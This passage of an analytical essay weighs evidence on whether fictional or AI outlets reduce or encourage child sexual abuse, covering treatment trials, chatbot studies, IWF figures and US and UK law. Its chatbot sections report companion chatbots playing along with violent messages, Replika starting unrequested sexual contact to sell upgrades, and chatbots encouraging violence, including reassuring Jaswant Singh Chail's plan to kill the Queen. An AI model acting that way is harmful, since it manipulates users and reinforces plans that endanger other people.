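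Because there is so little evidence, the answer depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. According to *Child-like sex dolls*, the ethicist Litska Strikwerda would ban such dolls unless research shows that they protect children, whereas Danaher, in later work, favours experimenting with new technology over banning it immediately. Strikwerda's rule could make a ban permanent if the ban also stops the research, while Danaher's approach could expose children to a risk that nobody has measured. A patient may also take a prescription to mean that the clinician considers the material safe, which gives clinicians another reason for caution.

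### Forbid, tolerate or prescribe

A clinician could tell patients to give up such fantasies altogether. *Child-like sex dolls* argues that legal bans already imply this, by treating complete abstinence from sexual behaviour as the only legitimate way to live with the attraction. Some clinical authors object only to the material. Cox-George and Bewley, who reviewed the health implications of sex robots, advised against using dolls or robots in clinical practice. Harper and Lievesley (2020), in *Sex Doll Ownership*, point out that the review found no empirical studies and that the reasons for its advice included police interest, possible prosecution of clinicians and a hostile public. Clinicians have to take those risks seriously, but the risks have no bearing on whether a doll would help a patient.

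A more permissive clinician would tolerate private fantasy and treat whatever makes the patient dangerous. Lievesley and colleagues describe a model that supports this approach by distinguishing the content of a fantasy from the process of fantasising, and a passing thought from a scene that someone deliberately builds and rehearses. The therapist asks how often the patient fantasises, for how long, how intensely and for what purpose. Under this model, a fantasy about a child would call for treatment if it disrupted the patient's life, distressed him or made him more likely to offend. There are also ways to weaken a fantasy without forbidding it. In experiments that Lievesley and colleagues cite, people who moved their eyes from side to side while fantasising found the fantasy less vivid, less pleasant and less arousing.

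A few authors would go further and consider supplying material. Moen and Sterri suggest access through a psychiatrist, and *Child-like sex dolls* suggests studying dolls within existing treatment programmes, under close supervision. Ó Ciardha and colleagues reject AI-generated CSAM as an outlet, but they are open to research on "a carefully controlled form of synthetic material" for some individuals, provided it doesn't depict real children or draw on images of them. They add that any benefit might come more from meeting a need for relationships than from meeting a sexual need.

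Therapists disagree too. Harper and Lievesley cite a survey in which about two-thirds of clinical staff in sex therapy saw some use for dolls, but thought them better suited to treating sexual anxiety and erectile problems than problematic arousal. The therapists interviewed for *The Attitudes of Therapists and Physicians on the Use of Sex Robots* (2019) disagreed most sharply about patients attracted to children. Some thought a robot could give certain patients a substitute, while others feared it would intensify the urge to abuse.

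Of these three policies, tolerating private fantasy while treating risk seems the most defensible for now. A therapist can't enforce a ban on thoughts, and a patient who expects disapproval will probably stop mentioning them. Private fantasy also requires no new material that could spread to other people. Fantasizing may still strengthen the attraction, so the therapist should keep asking about it.

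### Treatments that used the fantasy itself

Therapists have used patients' fantasies in treatment, but to weaken the attraction rather than satisfy it. *Masturbatory reconditioning* drew on conditioning theory. Therapists reasoned that if pleasure had created the interest, it could also redirect it. In one version, the patient began with his usual fantasy and switched to one about a consenting adult just before orgasm. Over many sessions he made the switch earlier, until he no longer needed the original fantasy.

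*Satiation* was meant to make the unacceptable fantasy boring through repetition. The patient first masturbated to orgasm with an acceptable fantasy. He then described the unacceptable one aloud, at length, while he was least able to enjoy it.

Some patients' arousal changed, but most of the evidence came from case reports and small groups without proper controls. Therapists often judged success by arousal measured in a laboratory, which men can partly control, and a change in it doesn't show that anyone offended less. Treatment later moved towards managing thoughts, emotions and risky situations. Asking a man to rehearse abuse at length is hard to justify when nobody can show that it works.

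Neither reconditioning nor satiation supports prescribing an outlet. Reconditioning withholds the forbidden fantasy at the moment of orgasm, which is when an outlet would supply it. Satiation depends on repeating the same fantasy until it becomes dull, so fresh material would undo the treatment.

### What existing treatment achieves

Before prescribing an outlet, a clinician would need to know whether it works better than existing treatments or adds anything to them. The evidence for those treatments is modest. *A randomized controlled add-on trial of fluoxetine and cognitive behavioral therapy* (2024) finds no firm evidence that psychological treatment reduces sexual reoffending among people who have offended against children.

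The best-known prevention programme is Germany's Dunkelfeld project, founded in 2005, which treats people who seek help because they are attracted to children. An evaluation compared 56 treated people with 22 on a waiting list and reported improvements in several risk factors, such as attitudes that excuse offending and poor control of sexual impulses. But people were not randomly assigned to the groups, and other researchers have criticised the statistics. Both groups may improve over time, so the right test is whether treated people improved more than those who waited. With groups this small, that test can reliably detect only a large difference, of about 0.7 standard deviations.

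A later follow-up was discouraging. *Child-like sex dolls* reports that, over six years, 85.7% of participants said they had committed new or additional sexual offences after therapy. Of those, 95.8% had used CSAM and 4.2% had abused a child. One critic reads the results as showing that everyone who had offended before treatment did so again, and that 11.1% of those who had not offended before became first-time users of CSAM. These percentages fit a group of 56 people, 47 of whom had offended before. In that case, 48 people offended after therapy, two of them by abusing a child, and the 11.1% is one person out of nine.

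The follow-up had no comparison group, so these people might have done worse without treatment. Its measure also counts one lapse in six years the same as daily use. Still, it provides a baseline for new treatments. Relapse into CSAM use was very common in this group, so an outlet should be tested first on whether it reduces relapse.

Medication has stronger evidence, though only over a short period. Landgren, Malki and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Gonadotropin-Releasing Hormone Antagonist on Risk of Committing Child Sexual Abuse*, randomly assigned 52 men with paedophilic disorder to a placebo or to degarelix, which suppresses testosterone. According to a summary by SPS, a pharmacy service in Britain's NHS, the average risk score fell within two weeks from 7.4 to 4.4 on the drug and from 7.8 to 6.6 on placebo. The men on placebo improved by 1.2 points, 40% as much as the men on the drug.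 If a study of an outlet had no placebo group, researchers could easily mistake a similar improvement for a benefit of the outlet.

Degarelix reduces sexual desire instead of satisfying it, as an outlet would. *The Off-Label Use of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors for Sexual Behavior Management* (2025) lists injection-site reactions and raised liver enzymes among its side effects. In a trial of the drug, two men taking it reported suicidal thoughts, though the difference from placebo was not statistically significant. The trial did not measure reoffending, but an outside expert told Psychiatric News, in *Fast-Acting Hormone Suppressor May Help Men With Pedophilic Disorder*, that it was a valid randomised study "in a field that has virtually none".

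Lätth, Landgren and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of internet-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy*, tested an online therapy called Prevent It on 160 people who had viewed CSAM in the previous week, most of them recruited through dark web forums. Half received eight weeks of therapy with written feedback from a therapist, and the other half received an eight-week placebo that looked like therapy but left out the active techniques. Reported viewing time fell 0.18 standard deviations more in the therapy group. This means that a randomly chosen person from the therapy group would show a larger fall than a randomly chosen person from the placebo group about 55% of the time.

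The true effect of therapy could be larger, because some of the placebo may have helped, such as an exercise that asked people to write a letter to a child they had seen in CSAM. Only 14 of the 80 people assigned to therapy finished all eight parts, compared with 27 of the 80 on placebo. A second trial, with 203 participants and a waiting list as the control, ended in February 2025, according to BiotechHunter's *Prevent It 2.0/GPP*. This trial can't separate the effect of therapy from the effect of expecting to improve, since people on a waiting list know they are not being treated.

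A fictional outlet could compete with these treatments even if its effect were modest. If it reduced CSAM use by 0.3 standard deviations compared with a good placebo, it would do better than Prevent It did. But unlike degarelix and Prevent It, no fictional outlet has shown a benefit in a randomised trial.

### Is it like prescribing methadone?

Supporters of a clinical outlet sometimes compare it with drug treatment. Doctors give methadone to people addicted to heroin and, in some countries, prescribe heroin itself when methadone has not helped. They accept that some patients will not stop using opioids and try to make that use less dangerous. Ó Ciardha and colleagues reject the comparison because a clinic can measure and supervise a drug, whereas people use AI-generated CSAM in private and can easily copy it.

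| | Methadone or supervised heroin | Fictional outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | The clinic measures it | Nobody has defined one |
| Supervision | Staff can watch the patient take it | The patient uses it alone |
| Effect | It relieves withdrawal for a predictable time | Nobody knows whether it raises or lowers risk |
| Measuring success | Urine tests can detect street heroin | Researchers depend mainly on what patients report |
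| Evidence | Several randomised trials | No randomised trials |

A clinic could remove some of these differences, for example by lending out a fixed set of printed stories and asking patients about their effects every week. Prescribing only to patients who already have the attraction would also avoid much of the entry effect, as long as they didn't pass the material on to others.

Methadone would still differ from a fictional outlet in other ways. It prevents a withdrawal illness that drives people back to heroin, but there is no good evidence that a man who goes without sexual fiction about children suffers anything similar. When methadone treatment fails, the patient usually bears most of the harm, whereas a failed outlet may harm a child who never agreed to take part. The comparison therefore supports testing an outlet under supervision, and perhaps only on patients whom other treatments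 have not helped. It does not support unsupervised access, because the evidence for methadone comes from patients in treatment.

### What a trial would involve

Lievesley and colleagues propose starting with surveys and interviews about why people use fictional material, how often, and what it does for them. Researchers would then look for traits that make its use risky or protective. They would add fiction to an existing treatment programme, such as Britain's Healthy Sex Programme, only after those steps. If the results were good, they would test it in the community.

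The order is sensible, but some of the proposed studies would reveal little. An experiment that exposes healthy volunteers to fictional material and measures their aggression can't show whether fiction satisfies an attraction they don't have. The Healthy Sex Programme has a different problem, which is that its participants have offended and may have reasons to tell staff that they are improving.

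A better design would give every participant an established therapy and randomly assign half to read fiction about invented children and half to read equally absorbing fiction about adults. Any difference between the groups would then come from the content, not from orgasm, time spent reading or a therapist's attention. Participants would know which stories they had, so their expectations could still affect what they reported.

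Such a trial could measure CSAM use without being very large. If 86% of participants would otherwise relapse, as in the Dunkelfeld follow-up, about 70 people in each group could detect a fall to 66%. But the trial could not establish that the outlet was safe for children, because contact offences are too rare. At the five-year rate of 0.6% for men known only for CSAM offences, a group of 80 would produce about one recorded contact offence every ten years. Those monitoring the trial would not notice if the outlet doubled that rate.

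An ethics committee might refuse for that reason alone, since the people at risk are not the ones who consent. Prevent It shows that researchers can manage some of the other obstacles. Sweden's ethics appeals board allowed the trial, although every participant had recently broken the law. The researchers never learned who the participants were. They repeatedly gave participants links for reporting CSAM, asked whether they knew of any child in danger and explained that professionals must pass such information to social services. An independent body monitored the trial.

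Prevent It did not supply any sexual material, however, and a trial of an outlet would have to. In countries that criminalise written sexual stories about children, the therapist and the patient could both be committing an offence. *Child-like sex dolls* notes that a trial of dolls would require a special licence to possess them. Lievesley and colleagues add that in online treatment, the therapist and patient may be in countries with different laws. Clinicians also fear for their reputations, even where they would be acting legally.

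Researchers would also have to plan for the end of the trial. *Child-like sex dolls* describes interviews with doll users after bans came into force, mostly in Germany. Only a few had given up their dolls, but a minority said that losing this outlet had made them more likely to offend against a child. Users who want the ban repealed have a reason to claim this. But if the claim is true, taking the material away from participants could be dangerous, so researchers would need to keep treating and following them after withdrawing it.

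## What changes when the outlet is an AI system?

No published study has measured whether using an AI outlet makes someone more or less likely to commit an offence. The surveys of people who use AI-generated CSAM collected answers from each person only once, and experiments with bots have measured behaviour such as cooperation rather than crime. For now, any estimate has to be based on research on films, pornography and dolls.

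Some of that research should apply well to AI outlets. Orgasm lowers arousal for a while whatever the source of the material, and users of an AI outlet will differ from non-users before they start, as doll owners may. Other findings depend on conditions that an AI system changes. Violent films seem to reduce assaults mainly because the audience spends the evening in a cinema, without alcohol, watching a story that somebody else wrote. A man using a chatbot can be anywhere and can drink. He also chooses the victim in the story, and the chatbot responds to what he writes.

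### Material made to the user's taste

In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries by people who described their own chatbot use as addictive. They say chatbots attract users by giving them exactly what they want with almost no effort. Twenty-three entries described compulsive sexual use. Some of these users wanted scenes so unusual that they had not found them on pornography sites, and one compared his control over a story to a god's powers.

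Customisation could help prevent harm or encourage it. The catharsis hypothesis predicts that an outlet brings more relief the more closely it matches the desire. If that is right, tailored fiction should satisfy people better than ready-made pornography, and someone attracted to children might have less reason to look for recordings of real abuse. But tailoring also lets people rehearse harm more exactly. Unlike someone watching a horror film, a chatbot user can give the victim his former partner's name, address and habits.

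An AI system's endless supply of new stories could keep a user from moving on to illegal material, but it also removes the boredom that might have ended the habit.

*Crossing the Line* examined five kinds of escalation and found that only movement towards niche pornography was linked to every measure of involvement with CSAM, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.33. Movement towards extreme or harmful pornography had no significant link with any of them. A taste for variety may therefore be a better warning sign than a taste for violence. However, the correlation with searching for sexual content depicting children depends on just two men.

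### A partner that answers and agrees

Unlike pornography and dolls, chatbots reply. *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) studied those replies using more than 30,000 screenshots of conversations with companion chatbots that users posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. The chatbots played along with roughly 60–70% of strongly sexual or violent messages and refused or deflected fewer than 10%.

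These figures are rough, because people post their strangest conversations and the AI model that classified the replies agreed with human raters only 61% of the time. A chatbot can also play along with a story without approving of the act. In one example, a user announced that he had murdered the chatbot's family, and the chatbot continued the story by calling him a monster.

Chu and colleagues conclude that users overwhelmingly start the harmful exchanges, but their own counts are less one-sided. Within the first four turns, chatbots used strongly violent language in 1,909 conversations and users did in 1,476. So in at least 433 conversations, the chatbot used such language in those turns and the user did not.

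Some chatbots also start sexual conversations. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) examined users' complaints about Replika, a companion app. In 177 of them (22%), users described persistent sexual behaviour that they had not asked for. In 93 (12%), they objected that the chatbot began a romantic or sexual conversation and then asked them to pay to continue. Unlike a doll, a chatbot can start sexual contact with someone who was not looking for it. This is a new route to an entry effect, and a company may profit from it.

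The popularity of violent characters is weaker evidence of harmful desires than it seems. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) found that 22% of popular characters on the role-play site Character.AI had descriptions connected with violence, but these characters were violent towards the user more often than the user was violent towards them. Someone who wants a fictional gangster to threaten them is not looking for an outlet for a desire to hurt people.

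A chatbot's agreement matters most when a user stops telling a story and talks about his real life. Unlike a horror film, a chatbot can comment on what he plans to do tomorrow. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* argues that customisable chatbots tend to reinforce a user's dispositions because, unlike friends, they rarely surprise him. If a user believes that his victim would enjoy the abuse, a chatbot could strengthen that belief by accepting it or weaken it by disputing it.

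Memory across sessions could strengthen either effect. Shen and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that remembers past conversations makes users feel understood and so keeps them coming back. Memory also lets a user continue one violent scene for months, which is closer to rehearsal than watching a series of unrelated films is. But a system with memory could also detect when the victim in a story gradually comes to resemble a real neighbour. Nobody has tested how memory affects users with harmful desires.

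### From chatbots to people

The designer Luria has proposed that a responsive object should give more relief than a pillow, because it reacts to pain as a person would. One of Luria's prototypes is a cushion that vibrates when someone sticks sharp tools into it. *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* describes this proposal but argues that people who mistreat humanlike machines are practising behaviour they may later use on humans.

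The closest study of abusive behaviour towards chatbots cannot settle whether AI outlets prevent real harm or encourage it. Pál, Zsido and Basler (2026), in *If it doesn’t have a soul, it doesn’t hurt?*, asked 289 people how often they had threatened, insulted or sexually harassed a chatbot, on a scale from 6 (never) to 30. People who had both bullied others and been bullied averaged 14.9, and those with little experience of either averaged 7.0. People who had mainly bullied others averaged 11.6, but there were only 11 of them, too few to show that they differed from the first group.

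So people who mistreat chatbots also tend to mistreat humans. For them, insulting a chatbot hasn't completely replaced bullying people, but they might have bullied people even more without it. Pál and colleagues think that insulting chatbots is more likely to be practice for aggression than a release from it, but they base this on earlier research on aggression rather than on their own one-time survey. Most participants were female students, and 79% had never used Character.AI, so many of the insults probably had nothing to do with role-play.

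Experiments provide better evidence that behaviour towards bots carries over to people, though the behaviour studied was not violent. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) had 4,171 Americans play ten rounds of a game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. Half thought their partner was human and half thought it was a bot, although a simple program made the choices in both cases. Everyone then played with a new partner who was human. In the first of two experiments, those who thought they had played a bot had about half the odds of cooperating with the new partner as those who thought they had played a human.

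Compared with a first partner that chose at random, one that always cooperated nearly doubled the odds of later cooperation, and one that copied the player's last move tripled them. The margins of error overlap, but the result suggests that a partner that pushes back teaches people at least as much consideration as one that accepts everything.

Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024), in *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, found a related effect in 1,261 people, who rated another person's work more negatively after working with an AI. Both teams randomly assigned participants, so these effects are probably causal. But they concern small decisions made soon after using a bot, and may not extend to acts as serious as assault. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, a review of research on AI assistants, concludes that their effect on how users treat people in real life is still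 unclear.

### Private, cheap and always available

Privacy removes some of the shame and risk that restrain people. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite Lawless Space Theory, which predicts more sexually harmful behaviour online where people expect weak enforcement and little accountability. Privacy could also help, because a man who would never tell a therapist about his attraction might tell a chatbot.

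Keeping people occupied is less protective when they can use the outlet anywhere, because it takes up their time without keeping them at home. One user in Shen and colleagues' data spent 25 minutes in a doctor's waiting room on a role-play in which a character tortured him, then felt guilty and deleted the app. For someone who wants to hurt others, using such an outlet in public could raise arousal near potential victims.

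Many of the users Shen and colleagues studied could not stop. Among 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 45 described relapse and 38 described withdrawal. But the reported symptoms don't include tolerance, the need for more and more to get the same effect. Arguments about escalation rely on that symptom. These users volunteered their stories and nobody asked them about tolerance, so its absence is only weak evidence that it is uncommon. The study also did not measure offending.

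Among users addicted to chatbot role-play, 18 of the 19 who tried a substitute or a hobby, such as writing stories or gaming, said it helped. At least for them, something other than the chatbot could satisfy the desire. But few of them are likely to have had harmful desires.

A low price attracts more users of every kind, so its effect depends on who they are. A doll costs money and may have to get past customs, which probably deters most people with only a passing curiosity. A free chatbot has neither barrier, so it likely has a higher ratio of new users to already inclined ones than dolls do, though nobody has measured this ratio for either.

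### Redirecting the user

An AI system can also interrupt someone and offer help, which a film or doll cannot. The best evidence comes from a much simpler chatbot on Pornhub's UK site. From March 2022 to August 2023, people who searched there for sexual images of children got a warning message and a chatbot that directed them to support. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British child protection charity that helped run the project, reports that in 82% of the sessions that triggered a warning, people stopped such searches after one message.

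Some of the people who stopped searching would have stopped anyway, and others may have gone to another site. The result therefore shows that many people will stop a search when challenged, but not that they will stop looking for CSAM or be less likely to abuse a child.

General-purpose chatbots have been much less consistent. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied the conversations of 19 people, most of whom said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. When users wrote about suicide or self-harm, the chatbots discouraged it or suggested outside help 56% of the time. When users wrote about hurting other people, which they did in 82 messages, the chatbots discouraged violence only 17% of the time. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged it, 33% and 17%, so encouragement was at least as common as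 discouragement.

These people are not typical users, and a few of them may have sent most of the violent messages. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, so the rates may not apply to current systems.

### Does AI-generated abuse material lead users further?

Ó Ciardha and colleagues make the most developed argument that AI outlets cause escalation. Their five-step argument concerns AI-generated CSAM rather than chatbots.

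| Step | Evidence they give | Is it about users of AI-generated CSAM? |
|---|---|---|
| The material seems safe and legal, so more people try it | In a British survey, 40% of adults thought it was legal or were unsure | No, it is about the general public |
| Users tell themselves that no one is harmed | Studies of people who used recordings of real abuse | No |
| They develop tolerance and want more extreme material | Studies of compulsive pornography use and of CSAM offenders | No |
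| Some move on to recordings of real abuse | Forum users discussed sharing AI images with others as a "gateway" | Yes, but it shows what they intended, not what happened |
| Some try to contact children | In a survey of CSAM users, heavier use and more extreme material went with contacting children | No |

Each step is plausible, and a few respondents in the Protect Children survey described something similar. But the argument applies findings about people who use recordings of real abuse to people who use synthetic images, and the two groups may differ. The first group has already crossed a legal and moral line that some of the second may be trying to avoid. The last step may also reflect a selection effect. Ó Ciardha and colleagues themselves call the evidence linking "no one is harmed" beliefs to offending scant.

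Most sources write that the material "may" lead people to offend. The Internet Watch Foundation (2026), a British charity that tracks child sexual abuse images online, states as fact that the material increases the risk of contact offending. This claim is too strong, because no study has measured the effect.

Ó Ciardha and colleagues also argue that the claim of harmlessness needs "extraordinary evidence". This is reasonable for images that use real children, since the harm to those children doesn't depend on what the viewer does next. The claim that viewing leads people to offend also lacks direct evidence.

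They remain open, though, to research on a controlled material, distinct from AI-generated CSAM, that involves no real child. Written fiction about invented people could meet that condition more easily than images. Their concern about customisation would still apply, however, because they mention chatbots as a way to make such material more emotionally engaging.

### Two violent plans

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, entered the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer that he was there to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a Replika chatbot he called Sarai, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*. The judge set out the order of events in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023):

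- **Early 2021:** Chail decided to kill the Queen, mainly to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre.
- **9 November:** He bought the crossbow.
- **2 December:** He joined Replika. Three days later he told Sarai that he was an assassin.
- **11 December:** He said that he would probably die. The chatbot replied that it wanted to prevent this and that his purpose was to live.
- **22 December:** He asked whether he could act sooner than planned, and the chatbot reassured him that he could.
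- **24 December:** He said that he would die the next day. The chatbot replied that it would never let that happen, but agreed that they would be united in death.

Chail made his plan months before he started using the chatbot and bought the weapon three weeks before, so the chatbot did not give him the idea, but it may have strengthened his resolve. The psychiatrists disagreed about whether he was psychotic, but the prosecution's expert thought the chatbot's support might have reinforced his intentions, and a psychiatrist who treated him thought he was especially vulnerable to its encouragement. Chail also said the prospect of joining Sarai after death was a major motive.

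Yet the chatbot may also have helped stop him. Chail told police that he gave himself up because he remembered its message that his purpose was to live. Hilliard accepted this account and sentenced Chail to nine years in custody, starting in a secure hospital.

The case shows that a companion chatbot can reassure a man who has described a real plan to kill someone. It can't show whether Chail would have gone to Windsor without the chatbot, or how often such conversations end in violence. Courts also rarely learn of cases where a chatbot talked someone out of an attack, since that person usually has no reason to tell anyone. And Chail told Sarai about a killing he intended to carry out, rather than acting it out in a story, so he wasn't using it as an outlet in the usual sense.

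Chail brought an existing plan to his chatbot, but in a second case, from Moore and colleagues' data, the motive came from a man's relationship with a chatbot. He believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, and wrote that he would find a way to kill the people responsible or die trying. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and, if he still wanted revenge, "do it with her beside you".

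## What other harm does AI-generated abuse material do, and how does the law treat it?

Even if AI-generated CSAM made its users less likely to abuse a child, it could still hurt the real children whose pictures are used to make it, help blackmailers, and take up the time of police who are looking for victims. These harms don't depend on whether the material satisfies or strengthens a desire, so legislators can act on them without first settling that question.

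### Children whose pictures go into the material

In *Harm without limits* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) describes a woman it calls Olivia, who was abused by a trusted adult from age three to eight. She is now in her twenties, and recordings of the abuse still circulate. Offenders have used them to train image models that can produce scenes of abuse that never happened. IWF analysts counted 202 custom models on one forum in December 2025, including some that reproduced the likenesses of identified victims, child actors and young athletes. Another survivor, Megan, told The Guardian that altered images could give the false impression that she had enjoyed the abuse.

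The IWF also cites a 2017 Canadian survey of people whose abuse had been recorded. Nearly 70% constantly feared that someone who had seen the images would recognise them, and 30% said this had happened. The survey predates AI image generators, but AI-generated images could cause the same fear, though only if they resemble a real person.

Some people who make fake sexual images of children are children themselves. In a 2023 Spanish case, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 said apps had been used to make fake nude pictures of them, and 11 boys had helped make or share the images. In South Korea's 2024 wave of sexual deepfakes, more than 80% of the people arrested were teenagers. Many of them were probably trying to humiliate someone they knew, so banning such images is unlikely to deprive them of an outlet that keeps them from offending.

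The harm is harder to judge when an image resembles no real child but comes from a model trained on abuse images. The IWF calls such training routine. The image is not victimless, because its maker has used images of a victim's abuse without consent. But if nobody can trace it to a particular child, it is less clear how much harm each further image adds.

### Blackmail, grooming and wasted searches

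With AI, a blackmailer may no longer need a real sexual picture of the victim, only an ordinary photograph. The IWF warns that AI may aid sexual extortion and notes that teenage boys are particular targets. Abusers can also send AI-generated images to children. In *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), published by Law.co, prosecutors accuse a Wisconsin software engineer of sending such images to a child under 16.

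Realistic synthetic images also make it harder for police to find real victims. IWF analysts can sometimes identify an image as synthetic only because they know the child and know that the event never happened. Police who can't tell the difference may search for a child who doesn't exist, or set aside a recording of a real child who needs rescue. Two judges in *Anderegg* cite a warning that offenders may disguise real recordings as synthetic. They also cite the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which says that even images depicting no real person strain police resources and make victims harder to identify.

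A ban on synthetic images would solve only part of this problem. Prosecutors would no longer have to prove that the child is real, but police would still need to know whether there was a real child to find. The ban would save police that work only if it reduced the amount of synthetic material.

### What the IWF counted in 2025

The IWF's analysts search for abuse material and check reports from the public, then assess what they find against UK law. The figures below come from the IWF's summary of the year, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. Approximate 2024 figures are the IWF's two-year total of 15,036 images and videos minus the 2025 figure.

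| AI-generated material | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic abuse imagery | 193 | 491 |
| Criminal images and videos | about 7,000 | 8,029 |
| Videos alone | 13 | 3,443 |
| Still images alone | about 7,000 | 4,586 |

The IWF prominently features a 26,385% rise in the number of videos, but that rise was from a base of only 13. Reports rose by 154% and the total number of items by only about 15%, while still images fell by about a third. The IWF's analysts think people making the material have switched from images to video as video models have improved. They also found 82 "prohibited images", a separate legal category that covers drawings, cartoons and non-photographic computer graphics.

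These counts cover only what the IWF found and judged illegal, so they can't show how much exists. The IWF acknowledges that the number of videos depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. It also can't see material on private devices or in encrypted networks. AI-generated items are still a relatively small share of the abuse material it handles, although the IWF (2026) says it found more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

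The AI videos were also more extreme. About 65% fell into Category A, the most serious class in UK law, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. This shows that people use AI to make very severe material, but it doesn't show whether they started with something milder.

### Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition

The US Supreme Court considered several of these harms in 2002, when it had to decide whether Congress could ban computer-generated images of children who don't exist. It relied on three earlier rulings:

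- ***Stanley v. Georgia* (1969):** The state can't punish someone merely for having obscene material at home. American law treats sexual material as obscene if it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, is patently offensive and has no serious value.
- ***New York v. Ferber* (1982):** States can ban the sale of sexual images of real children even if the images are not obscene. Making them involves abusing a child, circulating them adds to the harm, and selling them provides a motive to make more.
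- ***Osborne v. Ohio* (1990):** States can also punish people for having such images at home, because the aim is to protect the victims and destroy the market, not to control what the owner thinks.

In 1996 Congress extended the ban on these images to any that appeared to show a minor. The Supreme Court struck down the extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*. It held that *Ferber* and *Osborne* depended on harm to the children in the images, and a wholly computer-generated image shows no real child. It also rejected the government's other arguments.

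| Government's argument | Court's answer |
|---|---|
| Abusers could use the images to seduce children | The state can't ban material for adults because it might reach children |
| The images encourage paedophiles to commit abuse | The government had shown only a "remote connection" |
| Eliminating the market for real images requires banning virtual ones too | If the two were interchangeable, virtual images would drive out real ones |
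| Prosecutors can't tell real images from virtual ones | The state can't suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech |

The Court left room for the government to try again if it could show a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and abuse. Research on fictional and AI-generated material still has not established that connection. The ruling did not affect a separate ban on altered pictures of real children, which no one had challenged in the case.

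### Could synthetic images displace real ones?

The Court reasoned that few people would risk prison by abusing a child if a computer image would do just as well. If so, AI-generated material could protect children by reducing the incentive to record abuse, even if it had no effect on its users' urges. The argument holds only if viewers accept synthetic images, producers are responding to demand, and synthetic images carry less legal risk than real ones.

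Many viewers might accept AI-generated images in place of real ones, since most respondents in the Protect Children survey couldn't tell the two apart. But on the dark web forum that Samithamby and colleagues surveyed, people who had viewed both fiction and real images outnumbered those who kept to fiction. Fiction had not displaced real images for the people who viewed both. It may have for some of those who kept to fiction, but they might never have looked for real images anyway.

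IWF analysts often see AI-generated images posted alongside recordings of real abuse. Criminal cases also involve mixed collections. The US Department of Justice announced in *Repeat Sex Offender Convicted of Child Exploitation Offenses* that a jury had convicted an Ohio man, Cody Prater, of receiving and possessing both kinds of material. Cases that reach court are a poor guide to how common such collections are.

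The assumption about producers is doubtful too. If someone would commit abuse even without an audience for the recordings, losing that audience to synthetic images might lead him to record less but not to abuse less. Image models can also create new demand for recordings, because offenders use real abuse images to train them. The IWF reports that offenders trade collections for this purpose.

The Court's prediction has not had a fair test, however, because synthetic images are also illegal in many countries, which gives producers and viewers less reason to switch to them. Recordings of real abuse still circulate in large numbers, so synthetic images have not fully replaced them, but current evidence can't rule out a partial effect.

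To measure a partial effect, researchers would need to count new recordings separately from old ones that people keep sharing. They could not rely on the AI-generated share of all material, because that share can rise even when AI displaces no real recordings. In an invented example, if real recordings stayed at 100,000 a year while AI-generated items rose from zero to 25,000, the AI-generated share would rise from zero to 20%.

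### Private possession in the United States

Congress replaced the 1996 ban with the PROTECT Act of 2003. One provision prohibits obscene visual depictions "of any kind", including drawings, that show a minor in sexually explicit conduct. The minor does not have to exist. Prosecutors charged Anderegg under this provision with producing, distributing and possessing AI-generated images, and with sending them to a child. They accept that the images in the charges depict no real child.

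A trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal on 25 August 2026. PACT (2026), a child-protection group, notes that the ruling was unanimous. The government had argued that *Stanley* covers only obscene material showing adults, but the court replied that *Stanley* was based on the privacy of the home, not on what the films showed.

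The government also argued that the images could help abusers groom children, make abuse seem normal, sustain the market for real images and obstruct prosecutions. The judges found that the Supreme Court had already rejected each argument in 2002. On the link with abuse, they said the government had repeated its old case without adding support. When they looked at the research themselves, they found "inconclusive results".

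Judge John Lee, who wrote the opinion, also wrote a separate one asking the Supreme Court for new guidance, which a second judge joined. He quoted a 2002 opinion by Justice Clarence Thomas, who thought the government might be able to regulate a narrow category of lawful images if technology made it impossible to enforce the law against images of real abuse. Lee noted that some experts say technology may have reached that point.

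The ruling protects very little of what a user of an AI image generator does. Generating an obscene image of a child also counts as producing it, and Anderegg still faces the production charge. The ruling doesn't cover images of identifiable children or images that someone shares. It binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. In Ohio, which belongs to another circuit, the trial judge rejected Prater's argument that the Constitution protected his AI-generated images.

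Under American law, abuse images of real children are illegal whether or not they are obscene, but prosecutors using the 2003 provision must prove that a synthetic image is obscene. The US Department of Justice was therefore not quite right to say that "CSAM generated by AI is still CSAM" when it announced the charges against Anderegg.

### The United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan

Gullon-Scott (2026) notes in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* that the American protection for private possession has no real counterpart in Britain. UK law covers AI-generated CSAM regardless of how it was made or how realistic it looks. Images that look like photographs fall under the same laws as real photographs, and a 2009 law covers drawings and other non-photographic images.

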